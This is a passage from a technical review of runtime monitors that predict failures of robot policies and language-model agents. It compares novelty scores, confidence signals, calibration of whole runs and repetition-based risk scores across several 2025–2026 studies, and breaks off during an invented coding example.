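Confidence is also harder to measure. A robot's policy, the model that chooses its actions, usually has no fixed list of classes and therefore no MSP. Many current policies learn from human demonstrations to generate an action chunk, a short plan of future movements. The robot carries out the first few movements, and then the policy generates a new plan. Very different plans can all be correct. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, so plans that vary between the two don't necessarily indicate low confidence.

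### FIPER's two scores

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor called FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. It combines a novelty score for what the robot observes with an uncertainty score for what it plans to do. Developers need only a few successful runs (complete attempts at the task) to set it up, and no examples of failure. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each task on a real robot.

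The novelty score comes from random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs should then be close for similar observations, but they usually differ for unfamiliar ones. The score is the distance between the two outputs. Both networks take the features that the policy extracts from the camera images, so visual details that the policy ignores are less likely to raise the score.

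The uncertainty score is called action-chunk entropy. At each step, the policy generates a batch of 30 to 256 plans, depending on the task. For each future moment in the plans, FIPER divides space into small cells, counts how many of the planned gripper positions fall into each, and computes the entropy of this distribution in bits. The score is the sum over all moments. Suppose there are 32 plans. If they all put the gripper in the same cell at a given moment, the entropy for that moment is 0. If half put it in one cell to the left of an obstacle and half in one cell to the right, the entropy is 1. If every plan puts it in a different cell, the entropy is 5. The variance of the positions could be as high in the second case as in the third, even though the policy lacks a clear plan only in the third.

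FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a sliding window of recent steps, because one odd camera image may not matter. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step.

### Thresholds from successful runs

FIPER sets its thresholds with conformal prediction, a method that uses past examples to limit the rate of false alarms. The simplest version finds the highest score in each successful run and ranks these maxima from lowest to highest. With M runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the maximum in position

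k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a δ of 10 percent, k is 46. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its own maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 5 in 51, or just under 10 percent. With only ten runs, as in the tests on real robots, even the highest maximum leaves a 1 in 11 chance of a false alarm, so no finite threshold can guarantee a rate below about 9 percent.

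The guarantee limits false alarms during successful runs in familiar conditions. It doesn't set a minimum for how many failures the monitor will catch. Requiring both scores to be high can only remove alarms, so the combined monitor stays within this limit.

Römer and colleagues also tried two thresholds that change during a run, since the scores usually start low. The first, a conformal band, keeps the guarantee for the whole run. The second, which sets a separate limit for each step, is more sensitive but lacks that guarantee, because a run of 50 steps has 50 chances to cross a limit. FIPER's best results use the second threshold.

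### Familiar failures and novel successes

The robot's three simulated tasks were sorting blocks into boxes, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped object into place (PushT). Römer and colleagues created novel settings by changing the size or shape of the objects and, in the first two tasks, the position of the targets. The last two columns of the table are for a perfect novelty detector, which would stop every run in a novel setting and no others. They are calculated from Römer and colleagues' success rates and numbers of runs.

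| Task | Success in familiar settings | Success in novel settings | Failures a perfect novelty detector would catch | Successes it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 89% | 57% | 92% | 66% |
| Stacking | 60% | 36% | 83% | 64% |
| PushT | 40% | 29% | 54% | 42% |

Successes in novel settings were common, as were failures in familiar ones. A useful score therefore has to rank a failure in a familiar setting above a success in a novel one. Römer and colleagues tested this by comparing average scores for the four combinations of setting and outcome. Both of FIPER's scores were clearly higher for familiar failures than for novel successes, and the gap was wider than for the other observation-based or action-based scores they tested.

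Scores based on actions generally differed less between failed and successful runs. Römer and colleagues conclude that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs. But when they used each of FIPER's scores alone as a monitor, action-chunk entropy was more accurate than random network distillation. A gap between averages doesn't show how much the individual scores overlap, so it is a weak guide to how well a monitor will work.

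Later work also suggests that actions can be very informative. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on runs labelled as successes or failures, so unlike FIPER it needs examples of failure. The detector's only inputs from the policy are the size of the planned movements and how much consecutive plans disagree. It also receives the elapsed time and a description of the task. Huang and colleagues compared its AUROC over the first quarter of each run with that of SAFE-MLP, a detector trained on the same runs that uses the policy's internal features. ActProbe scored higher in three of five comparisons on tasks that appeared in training, and in all four on new tasks, where its average lead was 9 points. Huang and colleagues explain that internal features mix the appearance of a scene with the policy's behaviour, so a detector trained on them can learn what particular tasks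 look like.

### FIPER's results on five tasks

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on the three simulated tasks and two on real robots, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Detection time is the point at which the alarm comes in a failed run, as a share of the longest permitted run. Timestep-wise accuracy combines the two by counting a failure caught at 30 percent of the time limit as 0.7 instead of 1. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 50 percent on it. These are averages over the five tasks:

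| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 92% | 65% | 78% | 30% | 65% |
| Action-chunk entropy alone | 92% | 56% | 74% | 25% | 63% |
| Random network distillation alone | 89% | 45% | 67% | 18% | 59% |
| logpZO | 55% | 84% | 69% | 35% | 60% |
| STAC | 52% | 83% | 68% | 42% | 57% |

The last two are the main scores of two earlier systems, FAIL-Detect and Sentinel. FIPER had the best balanced accuracy on average, but not on every task. Its accuracy was 66 percent on sorting, 71 on PushT, 73 on stacking, 85 on the pretzel and 96 on the chair, though the pretzel and chair had only 20 test runs each. On stacking, a simple measure of distance from clusters of familiar observations reached 75 percent. FIPER also stopped about a third of all successful runs. Römer and colleagues acknowledge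 that its accuracy may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are expensive.

They then varied the rule and the type of threshold:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate limit for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
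| Either score is high | Separate limit for each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |

The methods in the first and last rows can be compared fairly because they caught about the same share of failures. Requiring both scores let many more successful runs finish, but the alarm came later. The table also shows that the guarantee covers little in practice. The permitted false-alarm rates ranged from 1 to 10 percent, yet even the strictest combination stopped 13 percent of successful runs. Many of the test runs took place in novel settings, and Römer and colleagues used the same successful runs to train the novelty score and set its threshold, which violates the guarantee's conditions.

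The sliding windows also affected performance. When the monitor used only the current step, it flagged most successful runs. When it added up scores from the start of the run, alarms came much later. Römer and colleagues found that such running totals detect failed runs mainly because failed runs last longer. But FIPER's best settings used windows of 25 and 50 steps. The 50-step window covered the whole of every PushT run, since none lasted more than 38 steps, and both windows covered whole runs on the chair task, where the limit was 22 steps.

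### A clock as a competitor

A successful run usually stops when the robot finishes, while a failed one often continues until time runs out. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor could gain from run length alone. They reran FIPER's code and added a clock that raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than successful runs usually do. The clock uses no camera images or actions.

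| Task | Balanced accuracy of FIPER | Balanced accuracy of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 73% |
| Stacking | 73% | 50% |
| PushT | 71% | 97% |
| Pretzel | 85% | 85% |
| Chair | 97% | 100% |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four tasks. This shows that balanced accuracy over whole runs is weak evidence of early warning, though it doesn't prove that FIPER was only measuring time. In a separate experiment with another robot policy, the clock's accuracy rose from 50 to 96.5 percent when Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending a run.

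Timestep-wise accuracy gives less credit for late alarms, and on that measure the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on stacking and the pretzel. Li and colleagues also tested the methods a quarter of the way to the time limit, using only the runs still in progress, which the clock can't tell apart. FIPER's balanced accuracy was better than chance on sorting (55 percent) and stacking (60 percent), but not on PushT (53 percent). Random network distillation alone did at least as well on sorting and stacking, with 57.5 and 65 percent, so FIPER's second score did not improve its early warnings on those tasks. These warnings therefore contain some information, but much less than FIPER's overall accuracy suggests.

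### FAIL-Detect

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats failure detection as novelty detection. Its system, FAIL-Detect, uses one score and a conformal band. Of the several scores compared, the most reliable was logpZO, which is computed only from the robot's observations. A model learns to turn familiar observations into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. The score is the squared distance between the model's output and the centre of that distribution, and it tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

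logpZO was among the three best scores in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on real robots. On one task, it took 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which must generate a large batch of plans.

Tests of real robots in new conditions showed the weakness of a novelty score. One robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. Another had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. When thresholds were set using runs in familiar conditions, most scores became less accurate, and at times almost every successful run triggered an alarm. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were justified, because the robot was often slow or jerky even when it finished the task. Setting thresholds using successful runs in the new conditions could reduce the problem, but a developer can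 do this only for conditions known in advance.

### Sentinel

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which detects failures from the robot's behaviour rather than the novelty of the scene. It divides failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps changing its plan and may hit something. In a task progression failure, the robot acts steadily but gets no closer to finishing, for example because it stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place.

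To detect erratic failures, Sentinel uses STAC, which compares consecutive batches of plans. If the robot carries out only the first few movements of a plan before making a new one, the two plans overlap in time. STAC measures how much the two distributions of planned movements differ over the overlap, sums these differences during the run, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a conformal threshold.

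To detect a lack of progress, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video. The prompt includes a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model classifies whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, took an average of 14 seconds to reply. Agia argues that this delay is acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one. When given only a single image instead of the video, the model labelled every successful run in one test as a failure.

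Sentinel raises an alarm when either of its two detectors, STAC or a vision-language model, does. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, the policy succeeded in 41 percent of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three novelty scores based on image features flagged all of these successes. STAC flagged only 7 percent of them and caught 99 percent of the failures. But in tests designed to produce steady failures, STAC caught only 44 percent. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 percent and increased false alarms by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

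### What "both" and "either" miss

The following table applies the two rules to FIPER's scores in six hypothetical runs:

| Run | Novelty | Action entropy | Alarm if both are high | Alarm if either is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar blocks, robot steadily puts one in the wrong box | Low | Low | Missed failure | Missed failure |
| Familiar blocks, robot can't settle on a grip and drops one | Low | High | Missed failure | Caught |
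| Unusually large block, robot confidently grips it too low | High | Low | Missed failure | Caught |
| Unusually large block, robot can't settle on a grip and drops it | High | High | Caught | Caught |
| Towel in a new colour, robot folds it correctly | High | Low | Left alone | False alarm |
| Familiar towel, robot wavers but folds it correctly | Low | High | Left alone | False alarm |

The "both" rule works well when detectors often raise false alarms but for different reasons. The robot doesn't stop just because it sees an unfamiliar towel or hesitates for a moment. However, the rule misses any failure that only one detector can catch. The "either" rule catches those failures but raises a false alarm whenever either detector does, so it works best when each detector has few. This was mostly true of Sentinel's two detectors but not of FIPER's. Römer and colleagues also tried a weighted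 combination of FIPER's scores, similar to those used for classifiers, but it did no better and added a weight that developers would have to tune for each task.

Neither rule flags the first run in the table. Like the misread invoice, it is a steady, confident mistake in a familiar setting. Neither score is high, so changing how the monitor combines them can't help. The misplaced block may make later observations look unfamiliar, but FIPER would still raise no alarm if the robot carried on confidently. FIPER's high detection rate suggests that such failures were rare in its tests. They may be more common for robots that follow written instructions, because a robot can carry out the wrong task smoothly.

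A more recent "either" monitor, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It combines the Mahalanobis distance of a policy's features with disagreement between overlapping plans. Across six real tasks and two policies, only the combination did well on nearly all of them, although one of its parts was sometimes much better on a particular task. When one policy stacked blocks, for example, plan disagreement alone had an area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the combination. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction. They suggest adding a vision-language model, as Sentinel does, to compare what the robot is doing with what it was supposed to do.

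### When to hand control to an expert

A monitor may also need to decide who should act next. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench (short for "Yield and Request Control") to test this decision. A novice agent has mastered a set of training tasks and then faces different ones, such as a larger maze or a harder level of a video game. At every step, a coordination rule gives control to either the novice or an expert, so control can return to the novice. Each step by the expert carries a penalty, and the final score covers a range of penalties from low to high. The benchmark has 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks.

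Danesh and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger for calling the expert. Confidence-based triggers fire when a score computed from the novice's logits is too low. The novelty-based trigger, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and fires when a new input lands too far from its centre. The confidence-based triggers did significantly better in 10 of the 19 environments, with the largest differences in the video games and robot tasks. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple confidence scores are often enough when a change affects the agent's behaviour more than the appearance of its surroundings.

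This is limited evidence against novelty detection in general. Deep SVDD was the only detector of its kind in the comparison, and the confidence-based group included energy and the maximum logit, which researchers who study classifiers use as novelty scores. Even the most successful methods came first in only 3 environments. Randomly calling the expert at a well-chosen frequency beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

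Danesh and colleagues had to choose thresholds without access to the expert or the new tasks, so a weakened copy of the novice stood in for the novice, and the original novice stood in for the expert. Choosing thresholds on the real test conditions instead brought little improvement in most environments, so poor thresholds were not the main problem. Replacing the threshold rule with a neural network that learned by trial and error when to call the expert helped more. The network did substantially better in 10 environments, although it had an unfair advantage because it practised on the test tasks with the expert present. In 15 environments, these networks worked better when they received the raw observations than when they received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The novice's own signals apparently lacked some of the information about when it needed help.

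## Language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a message to a customer, a command for a computer or a call to a tool (an outside program like a search engine or a payment system). The tool's reply is added to the text that the model reads before its next action, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows, as it can with a robot. A monitor has more ways to measure a language-model agent's confidence than a robot's, but novelty has no obvious definition here.

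### What counts as familiar

A classifier's developers can look through its training data to see which inputs are familiar to it. A large language model is trained on much of the internet, and companies that build agents on it usually can't inspect the data. The data almost certainly include customs declarations, for example. Hardly any situation would count as novel if anything that resembles the training data counted as familiar.

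The model may also be unable to handle an input that appeared in its training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that even a well-calibrated model must make up some facts of the kind that appear only once in the training data.

Developers therefore need a narrower definition. One option is to count a task or tool as familiar only if they validated the agent on it. This is easy to check for tools, because every call includes the tool's name. It is harder for tasks, because users describe them in their own words. "Pay this" and "settle the attached" may be the same task, while "pay this" with a credit note attached is a different one.

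Another option is to compare each run with logs of past successful runs, as FIPER does for robots. Logs show how the agent normally works, including the usual order of its steps. But a run recorded as successful may contain an unnoticed error, and old logs become a poor guide when the agent's tools change.

Under either definition, familiarity depends on the agent's own record, so a task can be familiar at one company and novel at another that uses the same model. Benign novelty is also likely to be common. An agent that has never processed a customs declaration for the wholesaler may still handle one correctly because the model's training data covered them. A long run can also become less familiar as it goes on, because by step 40 the history in the model's input is largely its own output. Lin and colleagues warn that confidence scores calibrated on early steps may not suit later ones.

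### Five confidence signals

**Token probability** is the measure most similar to MSP. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities penalises long outputs. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a command of 20 tokens scores 0.67 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.13. Averaging corrects for length but can hide a single doubtful token. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one digit of a payment has 0.5, the geometric mean is still 0.96.

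**Stated confidence** is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. It works with any model and adds only one line of text. According to Lin and colleagues, models tend to give high, round numbers, and training them on human preferences can make this worse. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in July 2026, reports that stated confidence did not reliably separate right from wrong answers across several model families. The clearest failure it reports was a DeepSeek model on a low setting, whose average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

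A language model can answer the same question differently each time. **Agreement between samples** is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

**Semantic entropy** improves on this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. Suppose the invoice agent gives ten answers to the question "When is this payment due?" Six mean "in 30 days" and four mean "in 14 days", so the entropy over the two meanings is 0.67. If all ten mean "in 30 days", the entropy is 0, however much the wording varies.

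Grouping actions is harder than grouping sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and that the same call may return different results at different times. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 outputs. An agent can't safely repeat a whole run that sends messages or deletes files.

**Internal-state probes** are small classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether its output is right. They take little compute to run at every step, but they need labelled examples and access to the activations, which many commercial providers don't offer. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found none that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions can also detect wrong actions during a long agent run.

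Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, tested three simple signals on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They averaged each signal over the run and measured how well it separated failed runs from successful ones. The figures are AUROC:

| Model and task | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 60% | 58% | 58% |
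| GPT-4.1, telecom | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 47% | 47% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 65% | 66% | 58% |

None of the signals was reliable, and the best one changed with the model and the task. The last row is also uncertain because Kimi-K2.5 completed 96.5 percent of the telecom tasks, so there were few failures to detect.

### Mistakes that repeat

Agreement and semantic entropy both depend on a model's wrong answers varying. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, agreement is 100 percent and semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a right answer it always gives. Adding other models that share the mistake doesn't help because, as Lin and colleagues note, any number of perfectly correlated votes provides no more information than one.

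Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such mistakes among hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. To exclude errors caused by missing knowledge, they kept only general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly every time in repeated tests. They then asked the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

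They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. For the basic version of Mistral, a small open model, about 20 percent of wrong answers had a probability above 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20 percent were above 0.9, so catching them would have required a higher threshold.

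Many of these confident errors disappeared when the prompt changed, but more persisted than chance would explain. Simhi and colleagues compared the child's questions with a second setting, in which a student named Bob answers questions for a test. They divided the number of questions with confident errors in both settings by the number with confident errors in either. For Llama on one question set, the result was 27 percent when they measured certainty by probability, compared with 4 percent for randomly chosen errors. When they used semantic entropy, it was 17 percent, compared with 3 percent.

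The results don't show how often current agents make such errors, because the models were small by 2026 standards (7 to 27 billion parameters) and the researchers chose settings that would produce mistakes. Bob, for example, was told that guessing is better than not answering. But confident errors were about as common in the 27-billion-parameter model as in the related 9-billion-parameter model, so these tests give no sign that size alone removes them.

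Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, place hallucinations on two axes, which gives four cases:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can recall the right answer | Confident error on a known fact | Hesitation |
| The model can't recall it | Confident guess | Hedged guess |

The rows roughly correspond to familiar and novel inputs, based on what the model can do rather than what its training data contained. Among errors on known facts, 9 to 43 percent had high certainty. To check that the models held the right answers, the researchers adjusted internal activations to steer the models towards the truth. This corrected up to 22 percent of errors on known facts but less than 8 percent of errors on unknown ones.

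Steering worked better where the right answer was available, which suggests that a model's activations contain information about some errors that its output doesn't, and a probe might be able to use it. Probes trained specifically on confident errors did 1 to 5 percent better than general methods for reducing hallucinations. This gain is small, and a developer would first have to collect confident errors to train on.

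### Guessing when the model could abstain

A model can also act as its own monitor by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

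Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge by a benchmarking firm, uses a net score of this second kind. It also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25 percent. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, not by the number it answered.

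Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the firm's late-2026 results, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Command A+ at 14 percent. Other leading models guess much more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, on an earlier version of the test in September 2026.

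A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0, so the rate should be read alongside accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 22 percent of its answers were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 percent imply that about 59 percent of its answers were right and 5 percent wrong. The more accurate model was therefore riskier to run without a monitor, at least on questions like these.

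### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated runs

A monitor for an agent has to judge the whole run, which researchers call a trajectory. Lin and colleagues show with a simple counterexample that the obvious approach, multiplying the confidence of the steps, can fail even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Even if an agent's confidence in each step is calibrated, no formula that uses only those confidences can always give the probability that the whole run succeeds. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and one toss of a fair coin decides whether each succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for both. The product of the confidences is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the confidences and their product are the same, but the run never succeeds.

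For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a success rate of 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855. An agent's steps are likely to be positively correlated, because a step that builds on a mistake is more likely to fail than one that builds on good work.

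The counterexample assumes that each step has its own local goal and that a failed step ruins the run. A developer could instead count a step as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards. The steps would then combine correctly, but nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is working, so the developer would have to estimate it, which is the original problem.

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between errors at different steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects. They counted a step as wrong if it increased the number of actions needed to finish the task, which a built-in planner can calculate. For one model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49 percent of runs would contain no wrong step, but the true figure was 62 percent. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14 percent and the true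 figure was 27 percent.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect, because multiplying inflated confidence scores compounds the inflation. In a separate experiment with chains of four questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 to 20 percentage points for single answers and 36 to 53 points for the multiplied scores. A developer can't assume the two effects will cancel out.

### Stated confidence against a step count

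In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues asked agents after every step to estimate the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared these forecasts with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. Two of the four models answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps per question. The other two worked in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps.

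The table compares the forecasts with the step count for the three open models. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success, in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step count | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 59% | 56% | 12.5 | 4.6 |
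| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 53% | 76% | 20.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 29% | 77% | 65.0 | 0.9 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence had a small advantage in AUROC, but it was not statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered more HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step count, which was no better than guessing, but their calibration error was 24.8 points. In ALFWorld, the step count was better on every measure. Llama's forecasts there were worse than guessing and tended to be higher in runs that failed.

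The step count does well in ALFWorld for the same reason that a clock did well with robots. Like the clock, it can't distinguish between runs that have reached the same step. The AUROC figures pool steps from all stages of a run, so stated confidence might still help to compare two runs at the same step, even though it scored lower overall.

All four models' forecasts became more overconfident as runs went on. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts averaged 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. An overall average hides such a change because the errors partly cancel. On HotpotQA, adjusting Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts to match past success rates cut their overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

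In ALFWorld, the agents also stated their confidence in each action. Their stated confidence was too low on average, even at late steps where the forecast for the whole run was far too high. Yet when the agents made their first wrong move, their average confidence in it was 86 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 84 percent for Llama, so a threshold of 80 percent would have accepted a typical first error.

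That error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. In about 60 percent of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, as measured by the planner, but only 10 percent of Qwen's runs with an error and 8 percent of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo the damage. An alarm that goes off only once trouble is visible may therefore come too late, even when the mistake is reversible.

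### A false premise

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Lin and colleagues distinguish between whether such an agent has identified the right part of the screen and whether its action is right given what it has identified. Most confidence scores cover only the second.

Suppose the invoice agent reads 7,150 euros from a screen that shows 1,150. It then checks that 7,150 is below the approval limit of 10,000, enters 7,150 in the payment form and confirms that the form matches its notes. Each of these later steps would be correct if the reading were, and the agent never looks at the original number again. Its confidence in each later step can be high and well calibrated, but that confidence contains no information about the misreading.

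More reasoning doesn't solve this problem if it starts from the same notes. A separate score for the reading could help, as could checking the screen again before the payment. Lin and colleagues also point out that a benchmark that records only task success can't show which of the two judgements failed.

### Repetition and stagnation

Other signals come from the agent's behaviour over several steps. In *From Sequence to Structure* (August 2026), Ma, Cao and colleagues looked for the riskiest step in each failed run. These steps had an average repetition score of 0.981 and a stagnation score of 0.883. The agents were repeating similar reasoning or tool calls and making little progress.

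These figures cover only failed runs. Without the same scores for successful runs, they don't show how well repetition predicts failure. Repetition can be good practice, as when a coding agent reruns the same tests while it fixes a program. The study also used its own risk score to select the steps, and that score may have favoured repetitive ones.

The stronger evidence comes from RUPA, the monitor that Ma and colleagues built. It treats a run as a network of events and links each new step to related earlier ones, such as a similar action, a failed tool call or the original request. Each link has a weight that depends on its type and age. RUPA then adds the uncertainty of the current step to the uncertainty it inherits from the past:

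R = U + 0.7 G + 0.3 m

U is the step's own uncertainty, based on its token probabilities. G is the weighted average risk of the linked events, and m is an average over all earlier steps, weighted towards recent ones. Suppose the agent confidently repeats a command that failed before, so U is only 0.05. The link to the failed command has a weight of 0.6 and a risk of 0.8, and a link to a harmless step has a weight of 0.2 and a risk of 0.1. G is then (0.48 + 0.02)/0.8, or 0.625. If m is 0.4, R is 0.61, more than ten times U.

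Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on customer service, command-line work and general research tasks with six open models. Its average AUROC ranged from 58 to 86 percent across the models, 1 to 5 points above the best of five other methods for each model. Other methods did better in 4 of the 18 individual comparisons. When the researchers replaced RUPA's links with random ones, its AUROC for one model fell from 71.8 to 68.1 percent, so the links provided useful information.

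In a test that bears directly on confident errors, Ma and colleagues grouped MiniMax-M2.7's runs on the research tasks by token entropy, so that the runs in each group looked equally confident. In the most confident group, RUPA had an AUROC of about 85 percent, compared with about 50 percent for scores based on token probability. An agent's behaviour can therefore show signs of failure even when the agent looks confident.

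The comparison doesn't include a step count, and longer runs give an agent more chances to repeat itself. But RUPA also did better than the other methods when each was given only a fixed number of early steps, which removes much of the advantage of using a run's length. RUPA would still miss the misread invoice, because there is no repetition to detect when an agent makes a confident mistake once and never revisits it.

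Repetition is also distinct from novelty, because an agent can get stuck on a task it has done many times with familiar tools, and it can get through a task it has never seen without getting stuck.

### Novelty signals

Early work on novelty for language models dealt with single outputs. In 2022, Ren and colleagues studied out-of-distribution detection and selective generation, which means withholding outputs likely to be poor, in models that write summaries and translations. They measured how far an input or output lay from the training examples in the model's internal representation. For selective generation, they combined this distance with the probability the model assigned to its output. The distance had a clear meaning because the models had a known training set for the task.

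Researchers working on agents have moved from checking single outputs to checking whole runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes three attempts to detect abnormal runs. The first turned every step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists across each run and looked for outliers among the averages. This failed, with an F1 below 0.70, because averaging dilutes an unusual step. If one step in 20 lies 10 units from its normal position, the average moves by only half a unit.

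The researchers next trained a model to give similar representations to a task and a suitable run, so that a mismatch would stand out. For example, if a customer asks for a refund and the agent closes the account, each step may be ordinary but the run doesn't fit the request. F1 rose to about 0.82. However, training on one log format could make detection worse on another. The method also ignored the order of the steps, so the final design reads them in sequence.

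*TrajAD* (2026) trains a supervised detector on correct runs and on faulty runs made by altering correct ones. The detector checks each step's reasoning, action and result, and can halt the agent before the next step. General-purpose language models had difficulty telling the faulty runs from the normal ones. The specialised detector did better at this and at finding the step where a run went wrong.

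The word "anomaly" has different meanings in this work. A detector trained on inserted faults is closer to an error detector than to a novelty detector, even though it works with patterns of behaviour. It may miss kinds of fault that its developers didn't insert. An outlier detector, like other novelty detectors, can miss errors in runs that look ordinary and raise false alarms on runs that are unusual but correct.

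Few studies directly compare confidence and novelty signals for language-model agents. Lin et al., Oh et al. and Ma et al. compare ways of estimating whether a run will succeed, but none includes a detector for unfamiliar tasks or tools. The YRC-Bench experiments compared the two kinds of signal, but not on language-model agents. No established benchmark like FD-Shifts tests both kinds of signal on the same agent runs and reports results separately for errors in familiar situations and for novel situations.

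### One coding task

An invented example shows how the signals would differ. The wholesaler asks a coding agent to give free shipping on orders of 100 euros or more in its web shop and put the change on a test server. The agent has edited this program hundreds of times. It writes the condition as "total > 100", which wrongly charges for shipping on an order of exactly 100 euros. The existing tests pass because none uses that amount.

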